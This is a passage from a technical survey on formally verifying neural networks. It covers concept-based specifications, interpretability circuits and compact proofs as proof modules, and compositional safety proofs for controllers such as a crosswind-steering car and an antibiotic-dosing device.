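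*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network must match four outputs to four digits using addition constraints, and swapping the digits 1 and 2 still satisfies all of them. An engineer can look for such symmetries before training, because the search needs only the rules and the combinations in the data. Ruling out every shortcut would show only that a network with perfect answers on the training data has the right concepts on that data, not that g is correct on all images.

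### Using another network to define the concept

A proof about images needs a formal definition of "the image shows a stop sign". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network as the definition. They train this specification network to detect stop signs and state the requirement as "for every image, if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network slows down". Their verifier, which extends Marabou, analyses both networks on the same input.

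Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that a classifier predicts a class whenever a specification network detects it. On traffic signs, the verifier proved this for every network they tried, though the images were only 16 by 16 pixels and the classifiers had just three hidden layers of 12 neurons. On handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. They suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference.

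These proofs cover every possible input of that size, including noise, but only relative to the specification network. If both networks miss the same faded sign, the property still holds. It would also hold if the specification network never detected anything. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different designs, to avoid shared errors. The method also doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification, since it adds a network to the query instead of dividing one.

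In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP instead of training a detector for each concept. CLIP is a model trained on pictures and their captions, and it measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. They verify a classifier with ten classes, including trucks and planes. They fit a linear map from the 512 values in its last hidden layer to CLIP's internal representation, then score how strongly those values match captions about a concept such as wheels. One property to verify is that whenever the classifier answers "truck", "wheels" scores higher than "ears".

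Like Cheng and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues verify only the part of the network after the cut, and they assume that the hidden values stay within ranges recorded on real images. The remaining layer is linear, and each query took at most a few seconds.

They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Narrower ranges produced fewer and smaller violations, but the only regions without violations contained a single picture each. The proofs also depend on CLIP and on the map, which is imperfect. CLIP labeled one photograph of a plane "plane", but the classifier labeled it "ship". CLIP also labeled it "ship" when it received the classifier's hidden values through the map. Because the concept scores and the classifier's answer come from the same hidden values, the scores can repeat the classifier's mistake, and a proof that the scores and the answer agree would not reveal it.

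*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies a similar division to medical reports that a model writes from an image. Each report has separate sections for findings and diagnoses. A translation step turns the findings into a list of yes-or-no observations, and a solver checks whether the diagnoses follow from them under a set of clinical rules. A language model drafted the rules and clinicians corrected them. The guarantee covers only the report's internal consistency, so a diagnosis that follows correctly from an invented finding passes the check.

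## Could circuits found by interpretability research serve as modules in a proof?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and its activations, the values its neurons take. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that they claim carry out a particular behaviour. The parts may be neurons, convolutional filters or larger units. Circuits interest verifiers because researchers find them in ordinary networks, trained without concept labels. If circuits behave like modules, they might supply the narrow interfaces that layers lack.

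### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers test whether part of a network matters by replacing its activation with an uninformative value and measuring how much the output changes. They call this patching or ablation. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but the part may never take that value in normal use.

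A common search method starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time, usually from the last layer to the first. It patches each part and restores it if the output changes by more than a set tolerance. The parts left unpatched at the end form the circuit.

The earlier network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose researchers search for a circuit using the test inputs (0.2, 0.8) and (−0.1, 0.5). In both, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so h₂ is already 0 and patching it with zero changes nothing. The search returns h₁ alone as the circuit, which matches the network exactly on the test inputs. On the input (1, 0), however, the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1.

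### What a proof needs beyond the search

A proof needs a statement that holds for every input in a set. For example, the circuit above gives the same output as the network whenever x₁ ≤ x₂, because h₂ is then 0. On the full range of inputs, the best available statement is that the two outputs differ by at most 2.

The proof also needs a bound on the effect of everything outside the circuit. If the circuit's output never differs from the network's by more than δ, then a proof that the circuit's output is at most 3 − δ also proves that the network's output is at most 3. Here δ is 2, so the circuit would have to stay at or below 1, but h₁ can reach 2. The circuit therefore doesn't help prove y ≤ 3, although the statement is true.

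Using a circuit to divide a proof also requires contracts between the circuit's own parts. The search that finds the circuit returns only a list of parts, so someone must still state which values each part may pass to the next and prove that it passes no others.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) supply the first two of these by replacing the measurement in the search with a proof. They place a copy of the candidate circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. The verifier αβ-CROWN tries to prove that, for every input in a set, the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance. The search removes a part only if this proof succeeds.

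They tried the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, a classifier of traffic signs, a small ResNet that classifies colour pictures, and TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft from runway images. Each circuit had to match its network on three test images and on every image made by changing their pixels by up to a small amount. For comparison, they ran the same search with measurements on the test images alone, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuit also matched the network on all the altered images.

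| Network | Parts | Pixel change | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Parts in proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Colour pictures | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

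The sampled search took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. For the digit classifier, the proved circuit contained on average four neurons that the sampled circuit lacked, and was missing about one that the sampled circuit had.

The proofs are worst-case, but only for small neighbourhoods. Enlarging the neighbourhood can produce a circuit that contains nearly the whole network and therefore explains very little. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew to 29 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change to 0.01 left almost all eight filters in the circuit.

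The tolerance is also loose. For the digit classifier, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's score, but the other nine scores were unconstrained, so a circuit could pass and still choose a different digit. A stricter version required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. With this requirement, 73% of the sampled circuits held, compared with 19% before, and the proved circuits averaged 12 neurons.

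The results in the table also assume that everything outside the circuit outputs zero. In another experiment, the outside parts could take any combination of values that the full network gives them on nearby inputs, while the circuit processed the original images. Circuits found by proof passed this test every time, while those found by patching with zeros or averages passed in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network.

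A verifier could use such a circuit to check further properties of the same neighbourhood, with the tolerance as a safety margin. But finding the circuit increases the verification work, because every query includes the whole network plus the copy. The guarantee covers the circuit as a single block, so it provides no contract between the circuit's parts.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of how the parts work together could shorten a proof more than a list of parts can. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on a network small enough to check completely. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with only one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. It must output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Across 151 such networks, trained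 from different random starting weights, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

An attention head gives a weight to every position in its input and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Gross and colleagues found that the head in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and then copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 10, 40, 25, 7, the number 40 gets roughly 100 million times as much weight as 25, so the network outputs 40.

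Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that this bound is correct for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because a good one should give a tight bound from a short calculation.

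The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences without using the explanation. A shorter one uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. If the network is right on simpler sequences such as 10, 40, 10, 7 and 25, 40, 25, 7, it must also be right on 10, 40, 25, 7, which mixes them. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position.

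Still shorter proofs use the finding that the head almost ignores numbers far below the largest. The program doesn't check each small number separately. It takes the worst value that any of them could contribute and assumes that value for all of them. There are 100 variants, and these are the average results for four of the 102 proofs:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
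| All sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step in the last row recovers precision that is lost when a program bounds each term of a sum separately. Bounding hidden neurons by ranges causes the same loss. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, f and g, that both depend on a variable v. When v = 1, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. When v = 2, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9, but a program that adds the lowest value of each term gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines f at v = 1 with g at v = 2. Moving the average of g, which is 10 when v = 1 and 0 when v = 2, into the first term fixes this. The first term is then always 10, the rest of g is at least −1, and the program gets the correct bound of 9. Gross and colleagues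 could do this because they already knew which variables each term mostly depends on.

The proofs give a lower bound on the network's average accuracy over every sequence. Interpretability researchers usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages, whereas these proofs assume worst-case values for them. The bound therefore also measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely.

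Two follow-ups apply the method to other arithmetic tasks. One is on modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm but, according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), had either left the layer of ReLU neurons unexplained or listed its output for every input. Listing every output is feasible only for small inputs and doesn't shorten the proof. The paper instead treats the layer as computing a numerical integral.

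The other task is group composition, such as combining two rotations or reflections of a shape into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained how a network with one hidden layer does this. The network turns the two elements into matrices, multiplies them using its ReLU neurons and turns the product back into an element. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that this explanation, though supported by four lines of evidence, had missed much of the internal structure, and proposed a fuller one. Compact proofs gave useful accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the remaining networks turned out not to fit the new explanation. The failed proofs thus helped reveal cases that the explanation did not cover, which is useful even when nobody needs a guarantee.

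### Errors that grow from part to part

Gross and colleagues consider unexplained error the main obstacle to larger proofs. In their networks, a product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. The strongest pattern in this product, a preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But calculating the full product takes a lot of computation, so they also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small error. Because the program has no information about how these errors interact, it has to allow for them reinforcing one another as much as possible. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

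A network with many layers has the same problem at every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes out how it develops. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. If εₗ is the largest possible gap between the real activations at layer l and the crosscoder's description of them, then

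εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference and eₗ is the new error at that layer. With K = 2 and e = 0.1 at every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer and more than 100 after ten. Ranges passed across repeated cuts between layers loosen in much the same way.

Part of each new error comes from features that feed into the same neuron. If one feature adds 2 to a neuron's sum and another subtracts 1, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. The paper tests this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small story-writing language model. The full proof is meant to bound the model's average loss on a dataset. The bound is vacuous (too weak to be informative) for the whole model, but not for a single layer of neurons. Adding a penalty for interactions during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's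 share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the error in reconstructing the activations rose by about 20%. That should reduce the error per layer, but it doesn't remove the multiplication by K.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, approach the same problem with tests in place of proofs. They view an explanation as a program with one step for each component of the network, and they define functions that translate activations into the symbols that the program uses, and back again. Their axioms then require agreement in two ways:

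- Component by component: take the network's real activations before a component, translate them into symbols, run one step of the explanation, and compare the result with the network's next activations.
- Prefix by prefix: run the explanation from the original input up to a certain step, and compare the result with the network's activations at that point.

Further axioms require the final answer to stay the same when the explanation's output is put back into the network, for one component or a whole prefix. All the requirements are statistical, meaning they hold if the two sides disagree on at most a share ε of randomly drawn inputs. Palumbo and colleagues report an upper limit on ε with 95% confidence.

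Agreement component by component guarantees agreement of the whole only if the error rates are tiny. The whole can be wrong on an input only if at least one component is, so its error rate is at most the sum of the components' error rates. With twelve components that are each wrong on 3% of inputs, the whole could be wrong on up to 36%. With forty, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this problem because each contract holds for every value that meets its assumption, so there are no exceptions to add up.

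The main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or". The network has 512 hidden neurons in each block and is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first block parses the formula into clauses, and the second block uses 34 of its neurons to test assignments and answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

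The parsing step matched on every test formula, so its error rate is below 0.004%. The descriptions of the neurons were less accurate. A detailed description of when each neuron switches on, learned as a decision tree, was wrong about the set of neurons for up to 18% of formulas, and a simpler description was wrong for up to 31%. Yet the complete explanation disagreed with the network's final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas when it used the simpler description, and at most 1.3% when it used the detailed one. An explanation can therefore predict the network's answers well while getting the intermediate values wrong, and a two-part proof depends on those values.

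They also checked the best-known explanation of a modular addition network, in which a single transformer block adds numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles. The explanation passed on every test input when they counted two intermediate results as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. It failed on essentially every input when they instead compared one component's intermediate results after rounding them to one decimal place. For this network, whether the explanation passed depended on how the interface defined equality.

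### One layer of a language model at a time

Interpretability researchers often explain a language model by studying substitutes for parts of it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features, and a transcoder uses a few active features to imitate a layer of neurons. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. These labels describe the model only if the substitute computes nearly the same thing as the part it replaces.

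Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, attack and then verify such substitutes. In GPT-2, an older language model, replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym was enough to push about half of the 20 most active autoencoder features out of the top 20, on average across layers. They build a set of activations that covers rewordings of a sentence, and use a verifier to bound how much the layer and its substitute can differ on any activation in that set. This gives a worst-case guarantee for one layer and the rewordings of one sentence.

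The bounds grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there are still informative about the model. The verifier's imprecision can't fully explain this, since the largest differences found by direct attacks also grew. Including the verifier's bound in the substitute's training objective cut the proved difference at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

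These guarantees nearly have the form the sequential rule requires, since each covers every activation in a set A at one layer. The rule also requires a proof that the earlier layers produce only activations in A, and that proof is missing. Ladner and Althoff build A around the model's activations at that layer, because verifiers can't yet carry the set of reworded inputs through the whole model. They describe a proof linking all the layers as their vision for future work.

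### Parts that make up for removed parts

Patching can mislead the search for a circuit when later parts of the network compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from language models and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

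The circuit that researchers report can depend on the order in which they test a network's parts. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(1 − a), and the output is a + b, which is always 1. On the input x = 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so a produces the entire output. But if researchers patch a with zero first, b rises to 1 and the output stays the same, so they would conclude that a does nothing. If they patch b first, the output also stays the same, so they would conclude that b does nothing.

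Over all inputs from 0 to 1, the circuit that contains only b passes the check, because b is always 1 when a is fixed at zero. The circuit that contains only a fails whenever x is below 1. The passing circuit is therefore a constant, and in it b receives a value from a that it would normally receive only when x = 0. The proof is sound, but it describes the patched network and gives little information about what b does in the real one.

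Self-repair does not invalidate a proof about the unpatched network, since no part is missing there, but it makes patching a poor guide to which parts a contract should cover. McGrath and colleagues also found that removing one attention layer usually affected only a few of the later layers. The layers therefore seem fairly loosely coupled, which is more encouraging for verification.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

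Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a behaviour has only one explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different sets of directions in its hidden values.

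This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the network is really doing, but a much smaller one for a proof. The sequential rule needs only one valid intermediate assertion, however many others exist. The ambiguity causes trouble only when engineers want to reuse an assertion after retraining, since the network may then follow another of the possible algorithms.

### The cost of searching

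A network with 72 parts has 2⁷² possible circuits, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many to test. Faster searches give weaker guarantees about how small the circuit is. Hadad and colleagues' main method tests each part once, which takes 72 queries here. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed may take more than 2,600. A binary search, which they adopt from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, takes about seven, but it guarantees only that the resulting circuit contains at least one indispensable part. Each query is a verification problem that requires a lot of computation.

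Removing parts one by one can also stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and three hidden parts compute the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although the last part alone gives the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if a circuit must hold under every patching and if any value one part can take can occur together with any value another part can take. The second condition fails here because the two ReLU parts are always equal. It probably also fails in most trained networks, because their neurons all depend on the same input.

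They also found a way to tell how far a circuit is from the smallest possible one, using small sets of parts whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. Every valid circuit must contain at least one part from each set, which gives a lower limit on its size. For the digit classifier, some circuits from the simple search reached this limit, so they were as small as possible.

### Training networks to have cleaner circuits

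Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by changing the training, as designers of concept bottlenecks do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits in these transformers were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well. Removing only a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance on the task, so the remaining parts did not make up for the loss as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

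Sparse weights should help a verifier too. In an ordinary network, one weight can play a different role in each of many circuits, which makes it hard to separate the circuits' contracts. Circuits in a sparse network have fewer places to overlap and fewer variables at their borders. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike in the dense comparison model.

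Weight-sparse transformers keep only some of the language ability of ordinary ones. To reduce this loss, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between the two. A proof about the sparse model would carry over to the dense one only with a bound on the bridges' error for every allowed input, the same kind of bound that Ladner and Althoff need for their substitutes. The evidence for the small circuits comes from tests on selected tasks, including tests in which researchers removed the circuits. A verifier could compare each circuit with its full model, as Hadad and colleagues do, but a transformer trained on ordinary text is far larger than the image networks for which that check took up to 50 minutes.

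## How can a whole network be one component in a proof about a system?

The methods so far look for a useful place to split the network. A proof about a larger system can instead treat the whole network as one component. The interface is then the network's inputs and outputs, which engineers have to define anyway to connect it to the rest of the system.

In their 2018 proposal for autonomous systems, Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of an emergency braking system. A network classifies the traffic light in a camera image, and braking software uses the network's output to control the vehicle. The vehicle must stop within 3 seconds whenever the light is red. One contract covers the software and the vehicle together and requires the vehicle to stop within 3 seconds if the network outputs "red". A model checker can verify this contract without processing any images. The network's contract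 must then guarantee that the output is "red" whenever the image shows a red light.

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and there is no formal definition of the ones that show a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore group training examples that lie close together and share a label. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a group's centre. The proved statements form the network's contract. For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system with five inputs per network, the verifier proved properties of 177 regions. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory.

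The proof about the whole system covers only inputs inside a proved region. For other inputs, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a run-time guard, similar to Cheng and colleagues' monitor, that triggers a fail-safe action.

### One property for the network, one proof for the rest

Daggitt and colleagues look for a single property of the network that covers every input the system can produce. They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety requirement for the whole system, and ψ is a property of the network alone. The proof has two parts:

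1. ψ(N), which means that the network has the property ψ.
2. For every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds.

A neural network verifier proves the first part. People prove the second part in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of the mathematical proofs they write. The second part does not involve the network's weights, so after retraining, engineers only have to repeat the first.

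Many existing tools instead analyse the network and its surroundings together. They start from a set of possible states and over-approximate, step by step, the states the system can reach. The errors accumulate, and according to Daggitt and colleagues these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. A proof assistant can use induction, so analysing the network separately from its surroundings can give a guarantee for unlimited time.

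### A car in a crosswind

Their running example comes from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore, in which the controller was ordinary software. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. Its position p is measured in metres from the middle, so p must stay between −3 and 3 to keep the car on the road. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures the position with some error. The network c reads the latest two sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

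With primes marking the values one step later, each step works as follows:

- The wind changes by δ′, which is at most 1 in size: w′ = w + δ′.
- The car moves: p′ = p + v + w′.
- The sensor gives a reading with an error e′ of at most 0.25: s′ = p′ + e′.
- The network adjusts the velocity: v′ = v + c(s′, s).

The property ψ is that |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s| and |s′| are at most 3.25. The expression 2s′ − s equals s′ + (s′ − s), which is where, based on the sensor readings, the car would be next if it repeated its last move. The network's output must bring this forecast within 1.25 metres of the middle. For example, if the last two readings were 2 and then 3, the forecast is 4, and the network must output a value between −5.25 and −2.75.

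To prove that ψ keeps the car on the road, we calculate the next position:

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + c(s′, s) + w′ + δ″.

The car's last move was v + w′ = p′ − p, so

p″ = 2p′ − p + c(s′, s) + δ″.

The network only knows the readings, so we substitute p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e:

p″ = [c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e + δ″.

By ψ, the part in brackets is below 1.25 in size. In size, 2e′ is at most 0.5, e is at most 0.25 and δ″ is at most 1. The next position is therefore below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 in size, so the car is still on the road. The next reading differs from the position by at most 0.25, so it is at most 3.25 in size, and the assumption of ψ holds for the next step.

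This reasoning is circular, because the network steers correctly only if the readings are within 3.25, and the readings stay within 3.25 only if the network steers correctly. As in Abadi and Lamport's example with the variables c and d, induction over time makes the argument valid, because the network's output at one step can affect only later readings. For the base case, if the car starts in the middle with no sideways velocity, no wind and a reading of 0, then after one step only the change in the wind has moved it, by at most 1 metre, so the first two readings are within 3.25.

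"The car is on the road" is not an invariant by itself, because a car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 10 will be off the road after the next step. The induction hypothesis also has to include |p + v + w| < 2, where p + v + w is the position the car would reach next if the wind stayed the same. The same calculation proves this bound, which leaves out only the wind's change of up to 1.

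The bound of 1.25 in ψ is the road's half-width of 3, minus up to 1 for the wind and up to 0.75 for sensor errors. If a cheaper sensor could be off by 0.5, the network would have to keep the expression below 0.5 for readings up to 3.5. With a sensor error of two thirds of a metre, the argument would leave no margin for the network.

The simple controller c(s′, s) = s − 2s′ also satisfies ψ, because it makes the expression in ψ always 0. A network is therefore worth using here only if it does something else better, such as steering more gently, which ψ does not require.

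### The same property in three tools

The network in this example takes scaled inputs rather than metres, because networks usually learn better from inputs on a common scale. The software first converts a reading of x metres to (x + 4)/8, so the range from −4 to 4 metres becomes 0 to 1. If u′ and u are the converted readings, the verifier has to prove that |c + 16u′ − 8u − 4| < 1.25 whenever both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If an engineer makes a mistake in this conversion, the proof will be valid but will cover the wrong inputs.

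Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between the two versions of the property. Without a common tool, people write the property three times, once for training, once for the verifier and once for the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the three versions match. In the Vehicle language, they write it once, in metres, together with the conversion. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Vehicle was the only existing attempt to support this step in a programming language.

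Vehicle translates the property into a penalty for training the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for a proof assistant. In the proof assistant, the network appears as a function with two inputs and one output, along with the statement that it satisfies ψ. The person writing the proof can use this statement but can't see the network's weights.

Daggitt and colleagues used this method to prove the car safe in four proof assistants (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). When Agda or Rocq checks the proof, it can call Vehicle, which looks up the verifier's saved result and compares a fingerprint of the network file. This can reveal whether someone has replaced the network since it was verified. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not have this feature yet.

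Putting the network itself into the proof assistant would remove the need for the translation. But by 2024 the largest networks verified entirely in a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised verifiers could handle up to millions.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

Their second example involves continuous time. A device gives a patient doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic, at regular intervals. The network chooses each dose based on the current concentration of the drug in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

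In the standard model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then decays. The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds the limit. In the specification exported to Rocq, the limit is 30 and each unit of the dose adds about 0.0415 to that peak. If the current concentration is 20, the network may therefore choose a dose of at most about 240.

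The proof that ψ is enough requires the doses to be far enough apart that each one has passed its peak before the next. When the patient receives a new dose, the contributions from all earlier doses are falling, so their sum never again exceeds the concentration at that moment. The new dose adds at most its peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the concentration is again in the range that ψ assumes. By induction over the doses, the total stays below the limit at every moment.

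Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to satisfy ψ, and Marabou proved that it does. The rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and relies heavily on existing libraries about derivatives and limits. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

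The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that always gave a negligible dose would also satisfy ψ, but would leave the patient's infection untreated. As with the car, the proof doesn't show that the network performs well.

### What a user of the proof has to trust

The proof assistant accepts ψ(N) without checking it. If a bug makes Marabou report a false property as proved, the conclusion about the car may be false even if the proof assistant checks everything else. Vehicle's translation could also contain a mistake, although Daggitt and colleagues argue that the language is small enough to make this unlikely. Some verifiers can now output a proof that a separate program checks, and Daggitt and colleagues expect that Vehicle could use such proofs in future.

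Here too, the proof may not account for rounding in the deployed network, but proving a slightly stronger ψ can cover the difference. If an engineer knows that rounding changes the car network's output by at most 0.01, it is enough to prove the property with 1.24 in place of 1.25. Finding a reliable bound on the rounding error is separate work.

The physical model probably deserves the most scrutiny. The proof assumes, without proving, that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, so a single stronger gust would void the guarantee. The dosing model treats the body as one container of blood, assumes the network reads the concentration without error, and uses fixed rates for how fast the drug enters and leaves the blood. The Rocq proof works for any two different positive rates, but the verifier's result holds only for the chosen ones, so a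 patient with other rates needs a new run of the verifier.

### Starting from a controller that is already proved safe

In the car example, someone had to work out ψ by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives it from existing safety proofs. Control engineers often describe a safe strategy as a control envelope, which gives a set of permitted actions for each state. They can use KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with differential equations, to prove that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe forever.

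One example is a car that follows another car. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a constant speed under one condition on the gap and the relative speed, and any other acceleration under a second condition. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. The property ψ required of the network is that its action satisfies this formula in every state inside the invariant. The safety proof then applies to any network with this property.

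Such formulas often contain products and squares (a car's stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed), but most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that approximates the conditions by linear ones, sends those to an existing verifier and then checks possible counterexamples exactly. They tested it on cruise control, steering and networks that give vertical advisories to avoid aircraft collisions. For the collision-avoidance networks, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others.

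The two halves of these proofs came from different tools, and according to Daggitt and colleagues, people joined them on paper. The Vehicle project aims to close this gap but can't yet do so for nonlinear conditions. People can write these conditions in Vehicle, but the verifiers that handle them don't yet read the query format Vehicle requires.

### Splitting the task instead of the system

Finding ψ is the hard step, and some researchers avoid it. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues argue in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) that finding ψ is essentially the same problem as finding a loop invariant, so the split works only when someone already has such a property. The car example supports this, because its ψ comes directly from the induction. Teuber and colleagues rely on invariants that others have already found.

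Ivanov and colleagues divide the driving task into stretches of track. Their system is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that measures its distance to the walls with laser beams. They build tracks from five kinds of segment, which are straights and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, directions and speeds. They prove two things:

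- From any state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches its exit region without hitting a wall.
- Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of whatever segment comes next.

Together these show that the car can drive safely along any sequence of the five segments, however long. The entry region serves as an invariant that has to hold only where segments meet, not at every step. An algorithm proposes the regions from simulated runs. For the laser-guided car, it proposed an entry region 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide.

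The split also made training easier. They trained one small network for the 90-degree right turn and one for the 120-degree right turn, and reused them for left turns by mirroring the inputs. The network for the 90-degree turn also handled the straights. None of the larger single networks they trained on a whole track completed a lap. They say a single network might still succeed if it were bigger or trained with a different reward.

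The car can't see what kind of segment it is in, so another network predicts this from the laser readings. Ivanov and colleagues do not assume that the prediction is right. Each proof about a segment includes the predictor and all the driving networks, so the car is safe even where the predictor chooses the wrong driving network. This makes the proofs slow to compute. For each kind of turn, they divided the entry region into 1,000 cases, and an average case took between 6 and 12 hours. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, spread over an 80-core machine. Only about 5% of the time went into the networks. Much of the rest went into treating each wall that a laser beam might hit as a separate case.

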